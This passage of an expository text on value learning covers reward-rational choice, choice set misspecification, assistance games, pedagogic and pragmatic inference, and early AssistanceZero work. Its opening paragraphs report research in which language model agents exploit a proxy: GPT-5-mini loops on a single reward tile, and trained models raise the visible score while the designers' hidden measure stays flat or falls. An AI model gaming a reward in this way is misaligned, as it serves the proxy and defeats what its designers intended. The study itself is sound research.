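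Language models have also been trained on a great deal of text about what people want and about lava, unlike the robot in Lavaland. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested models from 2025 in text versions of some classic safety test worlds. The prompts gave only the map, the symbol for the agent and the possible actions. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly inferred that the tiles marked L were lava. On a racecourse, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking followed the circuit and completed laps without being told to, scoring 48 on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single reward tile and scored 13.

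A good prior about people's intentions can partly substitute for inverse reward design, at least for some models. But it did not protect models from the effects of training on a faulty proxy. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller open models directly on the visible reward, the visible score rose while the hidden one stayed flat or fell. The models were competent enough to find a locally rewarding routine early, and they settled into it before trying anything better.

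## What do the options a person did not take tell the machine?

Inverse reward design treats a written reward function as a choice among the proxies the designer could have written. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same idea to almost anything a person does around a machine. Pushing a robot's arm aside is a choice among possible pushes, and pressing an off switch is a choice between pressing it and leaving it alone. What the machine can learn depends on what else the person could have done, which people rarely state.

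### Turning behaviour into a choice

Jeon and colleagues need two ingredients besides the Boltzmann formula. One is the choice set C. The other is a *grounding function* ψ, which maps each option to a trajectory, or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The machine needs this function because an objective gives values to trajectories, and a shove or a sentence isn't a trajectory. The probability that a person with objective r picks the option c is then

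$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

The formula uses an expectation because an option can fit several trajectories. For example, the instruction "avoid the rug" fits every route that stays off the rug, so its value is the average value of those routes. Jeon and colleagues call any behaviour that this formula can describe a *reward-rational choice*. They call the choice *implicit* if nobody has shown the person the options.

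| What the person does | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories shown | Itself |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | Itself |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching off, or doing nothing | Staying put from now on, or finishing the planned trajectory |
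| Writes a proxy reward | Every proxy the designer could have written | The robot's behaviour in training under that proxy |
| Leaves a room in some state | Every state the room could be in | The past human behaviour that would have led to that state |

Suppose a cleaning robot is about to cross a rug. Stopping it is worth 0 to the person in either case, while letting it finish is worth −2 if they want a clean rug and 1 if they only want the job done. With β = 1, a person who wants a clean rug presses the off switch with probability 0.88, and one who only wants the job done presses it with probability 0.27. These probabilities are the same as in the walker example, so a press raises the probability of "clean rug" from 0.5 to 0.77.

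If the person was watching and did nothing, the same calculation lowers that probability to 0.14. If the person had gone out, both kinds of person would have left the switch alone, so the machine should keep the probability at 0.5.

The state of a room can also show which options people did not take. If a robot can reach its goal over a paved path or a carpet, and the carpet is pristine, people have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too. This inference needs an assumption about how long people have had to leave marks, because a carpet laid that morning would look clean whatever people wanted.

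Some signals fit this scheme less neatly. People tend to reward or punish a robot by comparing its behavior with what they expected, so Jeon and colleagues ground a punishment in the trajectory the person expected, which the machine may never have seen. They also had to modify the original method for learning from the state of a room.

Suppose the machine knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available option by an average of ε. Many probability distributions would fit, and the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy among them, so it adds no further assumptions about the person. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. This entropy argument is a good reason to use the Boltzmann formula when the machine knows nothing else, but a machine that knows the person overlooks things on low shelves should use that too.

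The common format lets the machine combine different signals by multiplying their likelihoods, provided the signals are independent given the objective. It also lets the machine work out which kind of feedback to request. In simulated gridworlds, Jeon and colleagues found that it was best to request demonstrations first and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, points out that the format can also supply the model of the person in an assistance game, where the machine learns the objective while acting on it.

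### The kind of feedback is also a choice

In Milli's example, a person can either correct a robot or switch it off. They may switch it off at once if they see it heading for a disaster, but try a correction if it is only doing something mildly wrong. A machine that considers only the press of the switch, and not the correction the person could have made, misses evidence of how serious the person thought the problem was.

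Jeon and colleagues call this decision a *meta-choice* and model it in two stages. The person first picks a kind of feedback, and then a specific option within it. If C<sub>i</sub> is the choice set for one kind of feedback, the probability of picking that kind is

$$P(C_i \mid r) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta_0\, \mathbb{E}[r(\xi) \mid C_i]\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\beta_0\, \mathbb{E}[r(\xi) \mid C_j]\right)}$$

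where the expectation is the reward the person can expect after choosing within C<sub>i</sub>, and β₀ sets how carefully the person picks among the kinds.

One experiment used simulated people in a gridworld with a goal and some lava. On one map, every available correction led through lava, so the person's best option was to switch the machine off. A machine that took into account that the person could have corrected it instead became more confident that lava was bad. On another map, correcting was best, and the machine learned that reaching the goal mattered from the fact that the person hadn't switched it off. Considering the kind of feedback the person passed up lowered regret, and it helped more when the simulated person chose the kind of feedback more carefully.

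Assuming that the person chose the kind of feedback deliberately did harm when the simulated person had picked it at random. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to drop this assumption for people who are bad at choosing the kind of feedback. Real people may also not know that the machine accepts corrections, in which case their use of the off switch is not evidence that they decided against a correction.

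### How people judge one another's choices

Psychologists have tested whether people draw such inferences about each other. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich. If hers was the only box with eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. If it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie.

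In the main experiment, 85 undergraduates each received 47 cards. Every card showed someone's choice between bags of candy, and the chosen bag always contained candy X. The participants ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a preference for X. About half the participants saw choices between sets of electric shocks instead, and ranked the cards by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X.

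Jern and colleagues compared these rankings with a model that applies Bayes' rule to the Boltzmann formula and values a bag at the sum of the values of its contents. The model had no parameters fitted to the rankings. For candies, its rank correlation with the participants' average ranking was 0.98. For shocks it was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on whether the model ranked choices by the expected value of X or by the probability that X was the chooser's favourite. Participants saw the strongest evidence when someone took a single X over a bag of four other candies. Taking X and three other candies over a bag with one candy was weak evidence, since almost anybody would do that.

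The experiment also shows why the machine has to consider people with other objectives. Jern and colleagues tried a model that asked only how likely the choice would be if X were the chooser's favourite. Its correlations with the participants' rankings were *negative*, at −0.51 for candies and −0.28 for shocks. They explain the failure with a small example in which each candy is worth 1 or 2, and X has an expected value of 1.40 beforehand:

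| Choice | Probability of the choice if X is the favourite | Expected value of X afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| X over A | 0.59 | 1.51 |
| X over A and B | 0.42 | 1.56 |
| X and A over X and B | 0.50 | 1.40 |

Adding B to the refused options makes the choice of X less likely even for someone who likes X best. But it reduces the probability by a larger factor for people who don't, so the choice becomes stronger evidence that the person likes X best. In the last row, X is in both bags, so the choice gives no evidence about whether the person likes X. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The Child as Econometrician*, apply the same reasoning to an experiment in which children watched a character called Squirrel take five toys of the same kind from a pool. If the pool held no other kind, Squirrel had to take those toys whatever it liked, so the choice gives no evidence about its preferences.

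A second experiment by Jern and colleagues settled a case that an older theory had left open. One person chooses a bag containing candies X and A over two other bags of two candies each, and another chooses X alone over two single candies. The first person gave up more candies, which suggests a stronger preference for X. But the second person got nothing besides X, which suggests that the second person's preference is stronger. Under the Bayesian model, the second person's preference is slightly stronger, and participants made the same judgment. In a third experiment, participants treated repeated identical choices as additional evidence, which would make no sense if they expected everyone to choose perfectly.

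A simpler explanation would be that people follow rules of thumb, such as counting the refused options. Jern and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of ten such features to most of the cards and tested it on the rest. For candies, it reached an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.98 for the Bayesian model on the same cards. The evidence for the Bayesian model is much weaker for shocks, where it reached 0.90 and a version of the weighted sum that guards against overfitting reached 0.88. A single feature outperformed the Bayesian model for 21 of 39 participants in the shock task.

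The Bayesian model also inherits the Boltzmann formula's flaw of counting a second, identical dry path as further evidence about the walker. Economists call this the red bus/blue bus problem, after an example in which a commuter gains a second bus that differs only in colour. Jern and colleagues note that other choice formulas can avoid it by treating similar options as related. Like Baker and colleagues' study, their experiments examine how observers interpret choices, not how the choosers decide.

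### The peanuts nobody saw

Participants in these experiments could see every option on the card, and knew that the chooser could too. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when the machine is wrong about the options. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but its packaging is dull and the shopper never notices it. A machine that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

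Suppose the shopper either likes flashy packaging or wants good value, with equal probability. Each kind of shopper assigns a value of 2 to the packet they prefer and 0 to the other. If β = 1 and the choice set has both packets, a shopper who likes flashy packaging buys the flashy packet with probability 0.88, and one who wants good value buys it with probability 0.12. Seeing the shopper buy the flashy packet therefore raises the machine's probability that they like flashy packaging from 0.5 to 0.88.

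The correct probability is 0.5, because the shopper saw only one packet and both kinds of shopper would have bought it. The error grows with more data, and after three such trips the machine's probability is 0.998.

This error harms the shopper if they want good value, because the machine will buy them the wrong peanuts. If they do like flashy packaging, the machine has become confident of the truth for a bad reason, and will probably serve them better than one that had correctly stayed at 0.5.

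### Five kinds of mismatch

Freedman and colleagues use two criteria to classify mismatches between the person's real choice set and the one the machine assumes. The first is whether the person had the best option in the two sets combined, according to the true objective. The second is whether the machine's set leaves out options the person had, adds options they didn't have, or both.

| Class | Did the person have the best option? | The machine's set | Mean regret |
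|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | Leaves options out | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | Adds options | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | Adds options | 0.228 |
| B3 | No | Does both | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because the machine's set can't contain an option the person lacked without adding something. The peanut buyer who likes flashy packaging falls in A2, and the one who wants good value falls in B2.

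The regrets come from simulations on four 20 × 20 grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their choice set, and the machine used the Boltzmann formula to infer the weights on lava and on each step taken. Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of choice sets on each grid for every class, giving 24 cases per class. Regret here is the reward lost by using the wrong choice set instead of the right one, so it is negative when the mistake helps.

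The median regret was zero in every class, because the wrong choice set usually changed the machine's beliefs too little to change its route. The high mean in B3 comes from a few cases with large regret, the worst at 24.7, while the worst case in B2 was 1.6. With only 24 cases per class, the B3 mean is very rough, but there is a clear reason why the large regrets occur in that class.

Suppose the person can show only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The machine's set contains that route but not the worse one, and its other routes are all shorter and have less lava. The person appears to have picked the worst route available, so the machine infers that they like lava and long walks, the opposite of the truth. This can't happen in B2, because the machine's set contains everything the person could have done, including the options they rejected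 as worse. It can't happen in the A classes either, because the person picks the best option, which is never the worst in the machine's set.

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random choice sets are unrealistic, so they also built one case around a plausible human bias. People may take the word "goal" to mean the place where a route has to end, but the machine treats it as just a square with a reward. The simulated person therefore considered only routes that ended at the goal, and had to demonstrate a long one through lava. The machine assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That one extra route led to a very inaccurate posterior and a regret of 0.666.

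### When the errors cancel

The mean regrets for A1 and A2 are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Let R(X, c) be the reward the machine earns if it sees the choice c, assumes the choice set X and acts on what it infers. If the person's real set is X and the machine assumes Y, then

$$\text{Regret}(X, Y) = R(X, c) - R(Y, c) = -\,\text{Regret}(Y, X)$$

Swapping the two sets turns a loss into an equal gain. So if every pair of sets is as likely as the same pair swapped, the expected regret is zero.

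The equation requires the person to make the same choice c from either set. This holds in the A classes, where the best option is in both sets and the simulated person always takes it, but fails in the B classes, because a person who had the better option would have taken it.

The other condition, that swapped pairs are equally likely, is doubtful outside a simulation, because designers who assume that a person could have demonstrated any trajectory will add options far more often than they leave them out. The theorem is also about averages, so it does not rule out errors in individual cases, such as the shopper with the wrong peanuts.

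### Too many options or too few?

All five classes assume that the person's choice is in the machine's set. If it isn't, the machine observes a choice that its model of the person rules out, which shows that the model is wrong. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the machine then fall back on a safe default behaviour. The other mismatches give no such warning, because the Boltzmann formula gives every option in the set some probability. Buying the flashy peanuts, for example, looks normal.

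Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large choice set, since this makes the harmless class A2 more likely and the dangerous B3 less likely. The drawback is that if the set includes every option, a person can never choose something outside it, so the machine loses that sign that its choice set is wrong.

*I Know What You Meant* (2020) recommends the opposite. It considers people who steer a robot with a joystick and can't make it perform every motion it is capable of. If one of them tilts a cup of coffee, the machine shouldn't assume that they could have held it level and preferred not to. The paper proves that assuming too few options is the risk-averse policy, with better learning in the worst case. With the peanuts, a machine that assumed the shopper saw only one packet would have correctly stayed at 0.5, but it would also have learned nothing from a shopper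 who did compare the packets.

In Freedman and colleagues' grids, machines that assumed too few options tended to become overconfident, and those that assumed too many tended to become underconfident. This is the reverse of what happens with the peanuts, so the size of the set doesn't settle the matter alone. Which options the person lacks probably matters more. A large assumed set turns B3 into B2, and B2 is still harmful on average. If people mostly lack good options, because they are clumsy with a joystick or overlook dull packaging, B2 will be common, and the case for a smaller set is stronger.

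### Actions the person may have meant

A person may have been trying to take an option that they didn't take. For example, a beginner at air hockey who narrowly misses the puck hasn't chosen to miss. So far, this section has counted such options as ones the person passed over.

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, build this into behaviour cloning. Their version, Counter-BC, surrounds each action a that the person demonstrated in a situation s with a set C(s, a) of all the actions within a distance Δ of it, any of which the person may have meant. The policy π is then trained to minimise

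$$\sum_{(s,a)} \; \sum_{a' \in C(s,a)} -\,\hat\pi(a' \mid s)\, \log \pi(a' \mid s)$$

where π̂ is the policy's own distribution, restricted to the set and rescaled to add up to one. The loss is lowest when the policy confidently picks a single action somewhere inside the set. Since a neural network tends to give similar outputs in similar situations, it settles on actions that fit together across the whole record, even if the person performed none of them exactly.

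With Δ = 0, this is ordinary behaviour cloning, which also copies the demonstrator's mistakes. With a very large Δ, the demonstrations no longer constrain the policy, so it can do the same thing in every situation.

Sagheb and Losey had 20 people teach a robot arm air hockey with a joystick, for two minutes each. They trained policies on samples of this play lasting 10 to 160 seconds. Robots trained with Counter-BC hit the puck more often than those trained with ordinary behaviour cloning or with two methods that give unreliable demonstrations less weight. Counter-BC also did better in most simulated tasks. The exception was when the simulated teacher usually gave exactly the right action and occasionally a random one. In that case, a rival method that follows the most common action sometimes did better.

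Counter-BC still learns a policy rather than an objective, so it shares behaviour cloning's weakness in new situations. It also needs a designer to choose Δ, who must in effect guess how clumsy the teachers are. If Δ is too large, the method removes things that people did on purpose, and it can do worse than plain copying. When there are two good ways to do something, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, it will probably learn only one. Sagheb and Losey expect the same if the teachers have different goals, so the robot would serve some of them and ignore the rest.

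## What changes when the person knows the machine is learning from them?

A person who knows that a machine is learning from their choices has a reason to choose differently. Inverse reinforcement learning usually models the person as pursuing their own goals without regard to the machine. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of teaching a machine to make coffee. Making a cup as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach it. It would be better to explain the steps, show where the spare supplies are, and let the machine try. To learn from such behaviour, the machine needs a model of a person who is trying to teach it.

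### The assistance game

An *assistance game* has two players, a person and a machine. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the objective behind it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the game under the name *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*. It keeps the states and the discount factor γ of a Markov decision process and adds:

- separate sets of actions for the person and the machine, whose actions together affect the next state;
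- a set Θ of possible objectives θ;
- a reward function R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ), which pays both players the same amount;
- a starting distribution over states and objectives, which both players know.

Chance draws θ at the start, and only the person observes it. At each step, both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. A solution is a pair of policies, π<sup>H</sup> for the person and π<sup>R</sup> for the machine, that maximises

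$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

In an assistance game, the person and the machine share a reward, which is always defined by the person's own objective. A machine that watches people in the morning will learn that they want coffee, and its goal will be to help them get it rather than to get coffee for itself. The person teaches and the machine learns whenever doing so raises the shared reward, although the game's definition requires neither.

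### From two players to one

Games with hidden information are hard to solve because the players' beliefs depend on each other. The machine has to infer what the person wants, the person has to guess what the machine has inferred, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this infinite regress by reducing the game to a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a problem with a single decision-maker who can't see the whole state.

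The decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and the person a rule, such as "if you want soup, add tomatoes; if you want a sandwich, add bread". The person knows their own objective, θ, and uses the rule to find their action. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's posterior over objectives.

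The number of rules is a problem. If the person has three actions and six possible objectives, the coordinator has 3⁶ = 729 rules to choose from, or 2,187 combinations with the machine's three actions included. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduces this search. Because the person knows everything, a planner that has fixed the machine's plan can work out directly what a person with each objective would do, so it only has to search the machine's three actions. In a cooking game with three possible recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved a game with six in about 0.3 seconds. The new method also works for a Boltzmann-rational person, whereas the original reduction required a perfectly rational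 one.

The solution describes the best the two players could achieve if they agreed on their policies before the person learned θ. A person can't be programmed to follow the agreement, so a real machine also has to work with someone who doesn't know about it.

### One paperclip and one staple

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to prove that acting as if alone is not always the best way to teach, even when the machine expects it. A person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the machine watches. Then the machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. It initially treats all values of θ as equally likely and assumes the person acts as if alone.

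Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person likes staples very slightly better.

| The person makes | Worth | The machine's average estimate of θ | The machine makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

A person acting alone would make two staples. The machine would learn from this only that θ is below 0.5, and it would then make far too many staples. By making one of each instead, the person gives up 0.02 in value now and gains 4.1 later. This slightly worse choice is informative because the machine assumes that only someone who values the two items exactly equally would make one of each.

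That inference is slightly wrong, since θ is 0.49, but it still leads the machine to the right action. Anyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55, does better by making one of each. A machine that accounted for this would infer from the choice only that θ lies in that range, not that it is 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea in a gridworld where rewards depended on 3 or 10 features of the map. A simulated person steered for the first half of the game, and the machine then took over from a random position, using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. One kind of simulated person acted as if alone. The other chose a teaching trajectory by the rule

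$$\tau^H = \arg\max_{\tau}\ \left(\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2\right)$$

Here φ(τ) holds the features of the trajectory, φ<sub>θ</sub> holds the features the machine would expect on average from someone with objective θ, and η sets how much reward the person gives up to match those expected features.

In the paper's example, the person who acted as if alone went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the machine learned little except where that spot was. The person who was teaching the machine visited both good areas. Across 500 random objectives, teaching led to lower regret and more accurate inferred objectives. It worked best when the machine assumed a moderately rational person. A machine that expects random behaviour learns nothing from the person's choices. If it expects perfect behaviour, many objectives would lead to the same path,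 so the person can't show the machine which one is right. The simulated teachers knew exactly how the machine would interpret them, which a real person could not know.

### Models inside models

A choice is *pedagogic* if the person makes it partly to inform the machine. A machine's interpretation is *pragmatic* if it takes this into account, much as a listener considers what a speaker could have said instead. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes these as nested models. A *literal* person acts on the objective alone, and a literal machine assumes a literal person. A pedagogic person chooses what would lead a literal machine to infer the right objective, and a pragmatic machine assumes a pedagogic person.

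Suppose a person demonstrates a route through a park, either over the grass or along the pavement. A literal person who doesn't mind people walking on the grass takes each route with probability 0.5, while one who wants to protect the grass always takes the pavement. If a literal machine starts from even odds and sees the person take the pavement, it assigns "protect the grass" a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

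A pedagogic person who doesn't mind the grass can do this calculation too. If they walk on the grass, the literal machine will give the truth a probability of 1, and if they take the pavement, it will give the truth 0.33. If the person chooses in proportion to these numbers, they take the grass with probability 0.75. A pragmatic machine that observes the pavement route therefore gives "protect the grass" a probability of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Another round of this reasoning gives 0.86, and further rounds approach 1. The pavement route becomes stronger evidence for "protect the grass" because someone who didn't mind the grass would more probably have walked on it to show that.

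Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, look for a point where further rounds change nothing. They let the person see the machine's action before choosing, and require two equations to hold together:

$$\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)}, \qquad b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

The first is the Boltzmann formula, and the second is Bayes' rule, which updates the machine's belief from b to b′. The value Q includes the team's expected future reward, which depends on b′. So how the person chooses and how the machine interprets the choice depend on each other.

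In one cooking example, a person wants soup but the machine's best guess is salad. The person waits for a turn. A pragmatic machine infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, and switches to soup. A literal machine that observes the same moves never infers that the person wants soup. With four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic machine and its pedagogic partner cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the person ignored what the machine might infer. With a very noisy person (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%, so teaching helped little.

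There can be more than one such solution. If a person can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object, the natural convention is for each button to request the object of its own color. But the opposite convention satisfies the equations equally well, as long as both players expect it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, and a machine that computes a different one would confidently infer the wrong objective.

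### A pilot study with twelve people

Malik and colleagues tested the two kinds of machine with 12 people. Each person cooked with two virtual robots, one that expected the person to teach it and one that assumed the person acted as if alone. The person had two turns to prepare one of two to five possible recipes and needed the robot's help to finish it, but only the person knew which recipe it was.

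The robot that expected teaching was only marginally better on average across all list lengths (p = 0.08). It was clearly better with five recipes but no different with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 people preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with.

Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary. The experimenters told participants which robot was the "student", designed to expect teaching, and which was the "observer", a hint that users at home wouldn't get. Ten of the 12 participants also had a technical background. Still, many participants reported behaving much the same with both robots. One said she picked ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as fast as possible, which is a form of teaching even when the robot isn't designed to expect it.

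The simulations in the same paper suggest that whether the person teaches matters more than whether the machine expects teaching. When a rational person taught, the machines that expected teaching prepared the right recipe every time, and so did a machine that assumed the person was rational and acting alone. When the simulated person didn't teach, success fell to about 70%, or about 40% if the person was also noisy, whatever the machine assumed. The main exception to this pattern was a machine that assumed the person was noisy and acting alone, which succeeded only about 75% of the time even with a good teacher.

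### When only one of them expects teaching

A machine often won't know whether the person is teaching. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse, and found an answer that holds in every game with a shared payoff. If U is that payoff, then

$$U(\text{pedagogic}, \text{pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{pedagogic}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{pragmatic})$$

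with the person listed first and the machine second. The proof takes three steps. The pragmatic machine is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, which gives the first inequality. The pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal machine as a literal person would, which gives the second. The literal machine is the best partner for a literal person, which gives the third. So it is safer to take a teacher literally than to look for lessons in the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching.

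The park can illustrate this. Suppose the machine must later decide whether to take a shortcut over the grass, which is worth 3 if the person doesn't mind and −1 if they do. After seeing the person take the pavement, the literal machine expects 0.33 × 3 − 0.67 × 1 = 0.33 from the shortcut and takes it. The pragmatic machine expects 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 and stays off the grass. Averaged over both objectives, the payoffs are:

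| | Literal machine | Pragmatic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic person | 1 | 1.125 |
| Literal person | 1 | 0.75 |

The pragmatic machine gains an eighth of a point if its assumption is right and loses a quarter of a point if it is wrong. The loss comes from literal people who don't mind the grass but happen to take the pavement.

Milli and Dragan then used recordings of 60 people from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Each person moved through a gridworld with tiles of three colours. Each colour could be safe or lose the person two points, giving eight possible objectives. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group learned that another person would watch their demonstration, and that they would also earn the points that person scored. Milli and Dragan gave the recordings to both kinds of machine and counted how often each picked the right objective.

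As the theorem predicts, a pragmatic machine did worse with literal people than a literal machine did with people who were trying to teach. The literal machine also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. The pragmatic machine should have done clearly better with them, as it did with simulated teachers.

Part of the reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it the way the model predicts. The literal model was a better fit for 30% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal machine's barely changed. But the pragmatic machine was still ahead in that simulation, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

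A more accurate model of the person didn't help either. Milli and Dragan fitted one that mixed literal and pedagogic choices, and it predicted people's moves far better than either model alone. The machine's inferences got no better. They proved that a model can even improve at predicting behaviour while getting worse at inferring objectives. It may gain accuracy on actions that already give the objective away, and lose it on the ambiguous ones, where the machine needs help. In their proof, the better predictor gives the true objectives a joint probability of 1/8 and the worse one gives them 4/27. (The paper prints 8/81 for the second number, a slip that would reverse the result.)

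### Signalling in a single move

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) defends the pragmatic machine. In its example, a person and a machine build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and each player will add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the machine gives the wide shape a prior probability of 0.2. A literal person who wants the wide shape must place a block at the side, while one who wants the tall shape is equally likely to place a block at the side or on top. If the person places a block at the side, the literal machine raises the probability of the wide shape to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33. The tall shape is still more likely, so the machine puts its own block on top. If the person starts on top instead, the machine adds a block at the side. Both first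 moves lead to the tall shape, so a person who wants the wide one cannot get it. This happens whenever the prior on the wide shape is below one third, even if the machine models the person as perfectly rational.

Suppose a pedagogic person wants the tall shape. Placing a block on top rules out the wide shape, while placing it at the side leaves some doubt. If the literal machine chooses its response with β = 1, starting on top is worth 1.76 and starting at the side is worth 1.32. A pedagogic person who wants the tall shape will therefore start on top, so one who starts at the side must want the wide shape. A pragmatic machine can infer this and build the right shape from any prior.

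Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution if every objective has its own signal and the person gives up nothing by signalling. Their algorithm checks these conditions in time proportional to the number of objectives times the number of actions for each player. The paperclip example would fail the check, since that person gave up 0.02 to send the signal.

The certainty also depends on the person choosing very carefully. After a block at the side, the same calculation gives "wide" a probability of only 0.31 if β = 1 and about 0.71 if β = 5.

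Lazarski and Fisac answer Milli and Dragan by arguing that a pragmatic machine is more responsive, whether or not its model is accurate, so the person has more control over the outcome. This helps someone who knows how to signal. But a literal person who wants the tall shape will place a block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic machine will then build the wide one. If people want the wide shape 20% of the time and the machine's prior matches, the pragmatic machine builds the right shape for 60% of literal people, and the literal machine for 80%. With perfect teachers, the pragmatic machine is right 100% of the time and the literal machine 80%. These results follow the order Milli and Dragan proved. Which machine is better therefore depends on how quickly people would learn the signals, and Lazarski and Fisac can't answer that because they tested their method only in calculations.

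### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

A person and a machine who meet repeatedly could develop their own signals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with T rounds. In each round, the person has a preference θ, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The machine sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then see the reward, which gives the machine more to learn from than the person's choices alone.

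They compare the two players with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, and define *assistance regret* as

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)})$$

where π<sub>A</sub> is the machine's policy and α is the fraction of the best possible total that the players aim for. Their algorithms run in polynomial time and work for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The regret grows no faster than about T<sup>3/4</sup>, so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, and over a long series the players earn at least about 63% of the best total. If they agree on a code beforehand, so that the person can spell out a new policy for the machine through a string of actions, the regret grows only as about √T.

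The fraction comes from a property of the problem called *submodularity*. The machine's policy works like a menu that lists one response for each action the person could take, and the person picks the best item for their current preference. Each new item adds less than it would have added to a shorter menu. Efficient algorithms can guarantee 1 − 1/e of the maximum for problems with this property. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in assistance games unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists expect. RP = NP would mean that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

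The 63% guarantee is for the worst case, and ordinary games may go much better. But it requires both the person and the machine to follow specified algorithms. It also assumes that the person's preferences don't change in response to earlier rounds, and it doesn't cover the usual assistance game, which is a long task with one fixed objective.

### Building houses in Minecraft

Most earlier experiments with assistance games had around ten possible objectives or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person can see a transparent blueprint of a house, but the machine can't. The world has 11 × 10 × 10 cells and ten types of block, counting air, so there are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible objectives. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each wrong one loses one.

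Ordinary reinforcement learning did badly. Early in training, most blocks the machine placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues' method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block the person wants in each cell and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, then uses these predictions to plan ahead.

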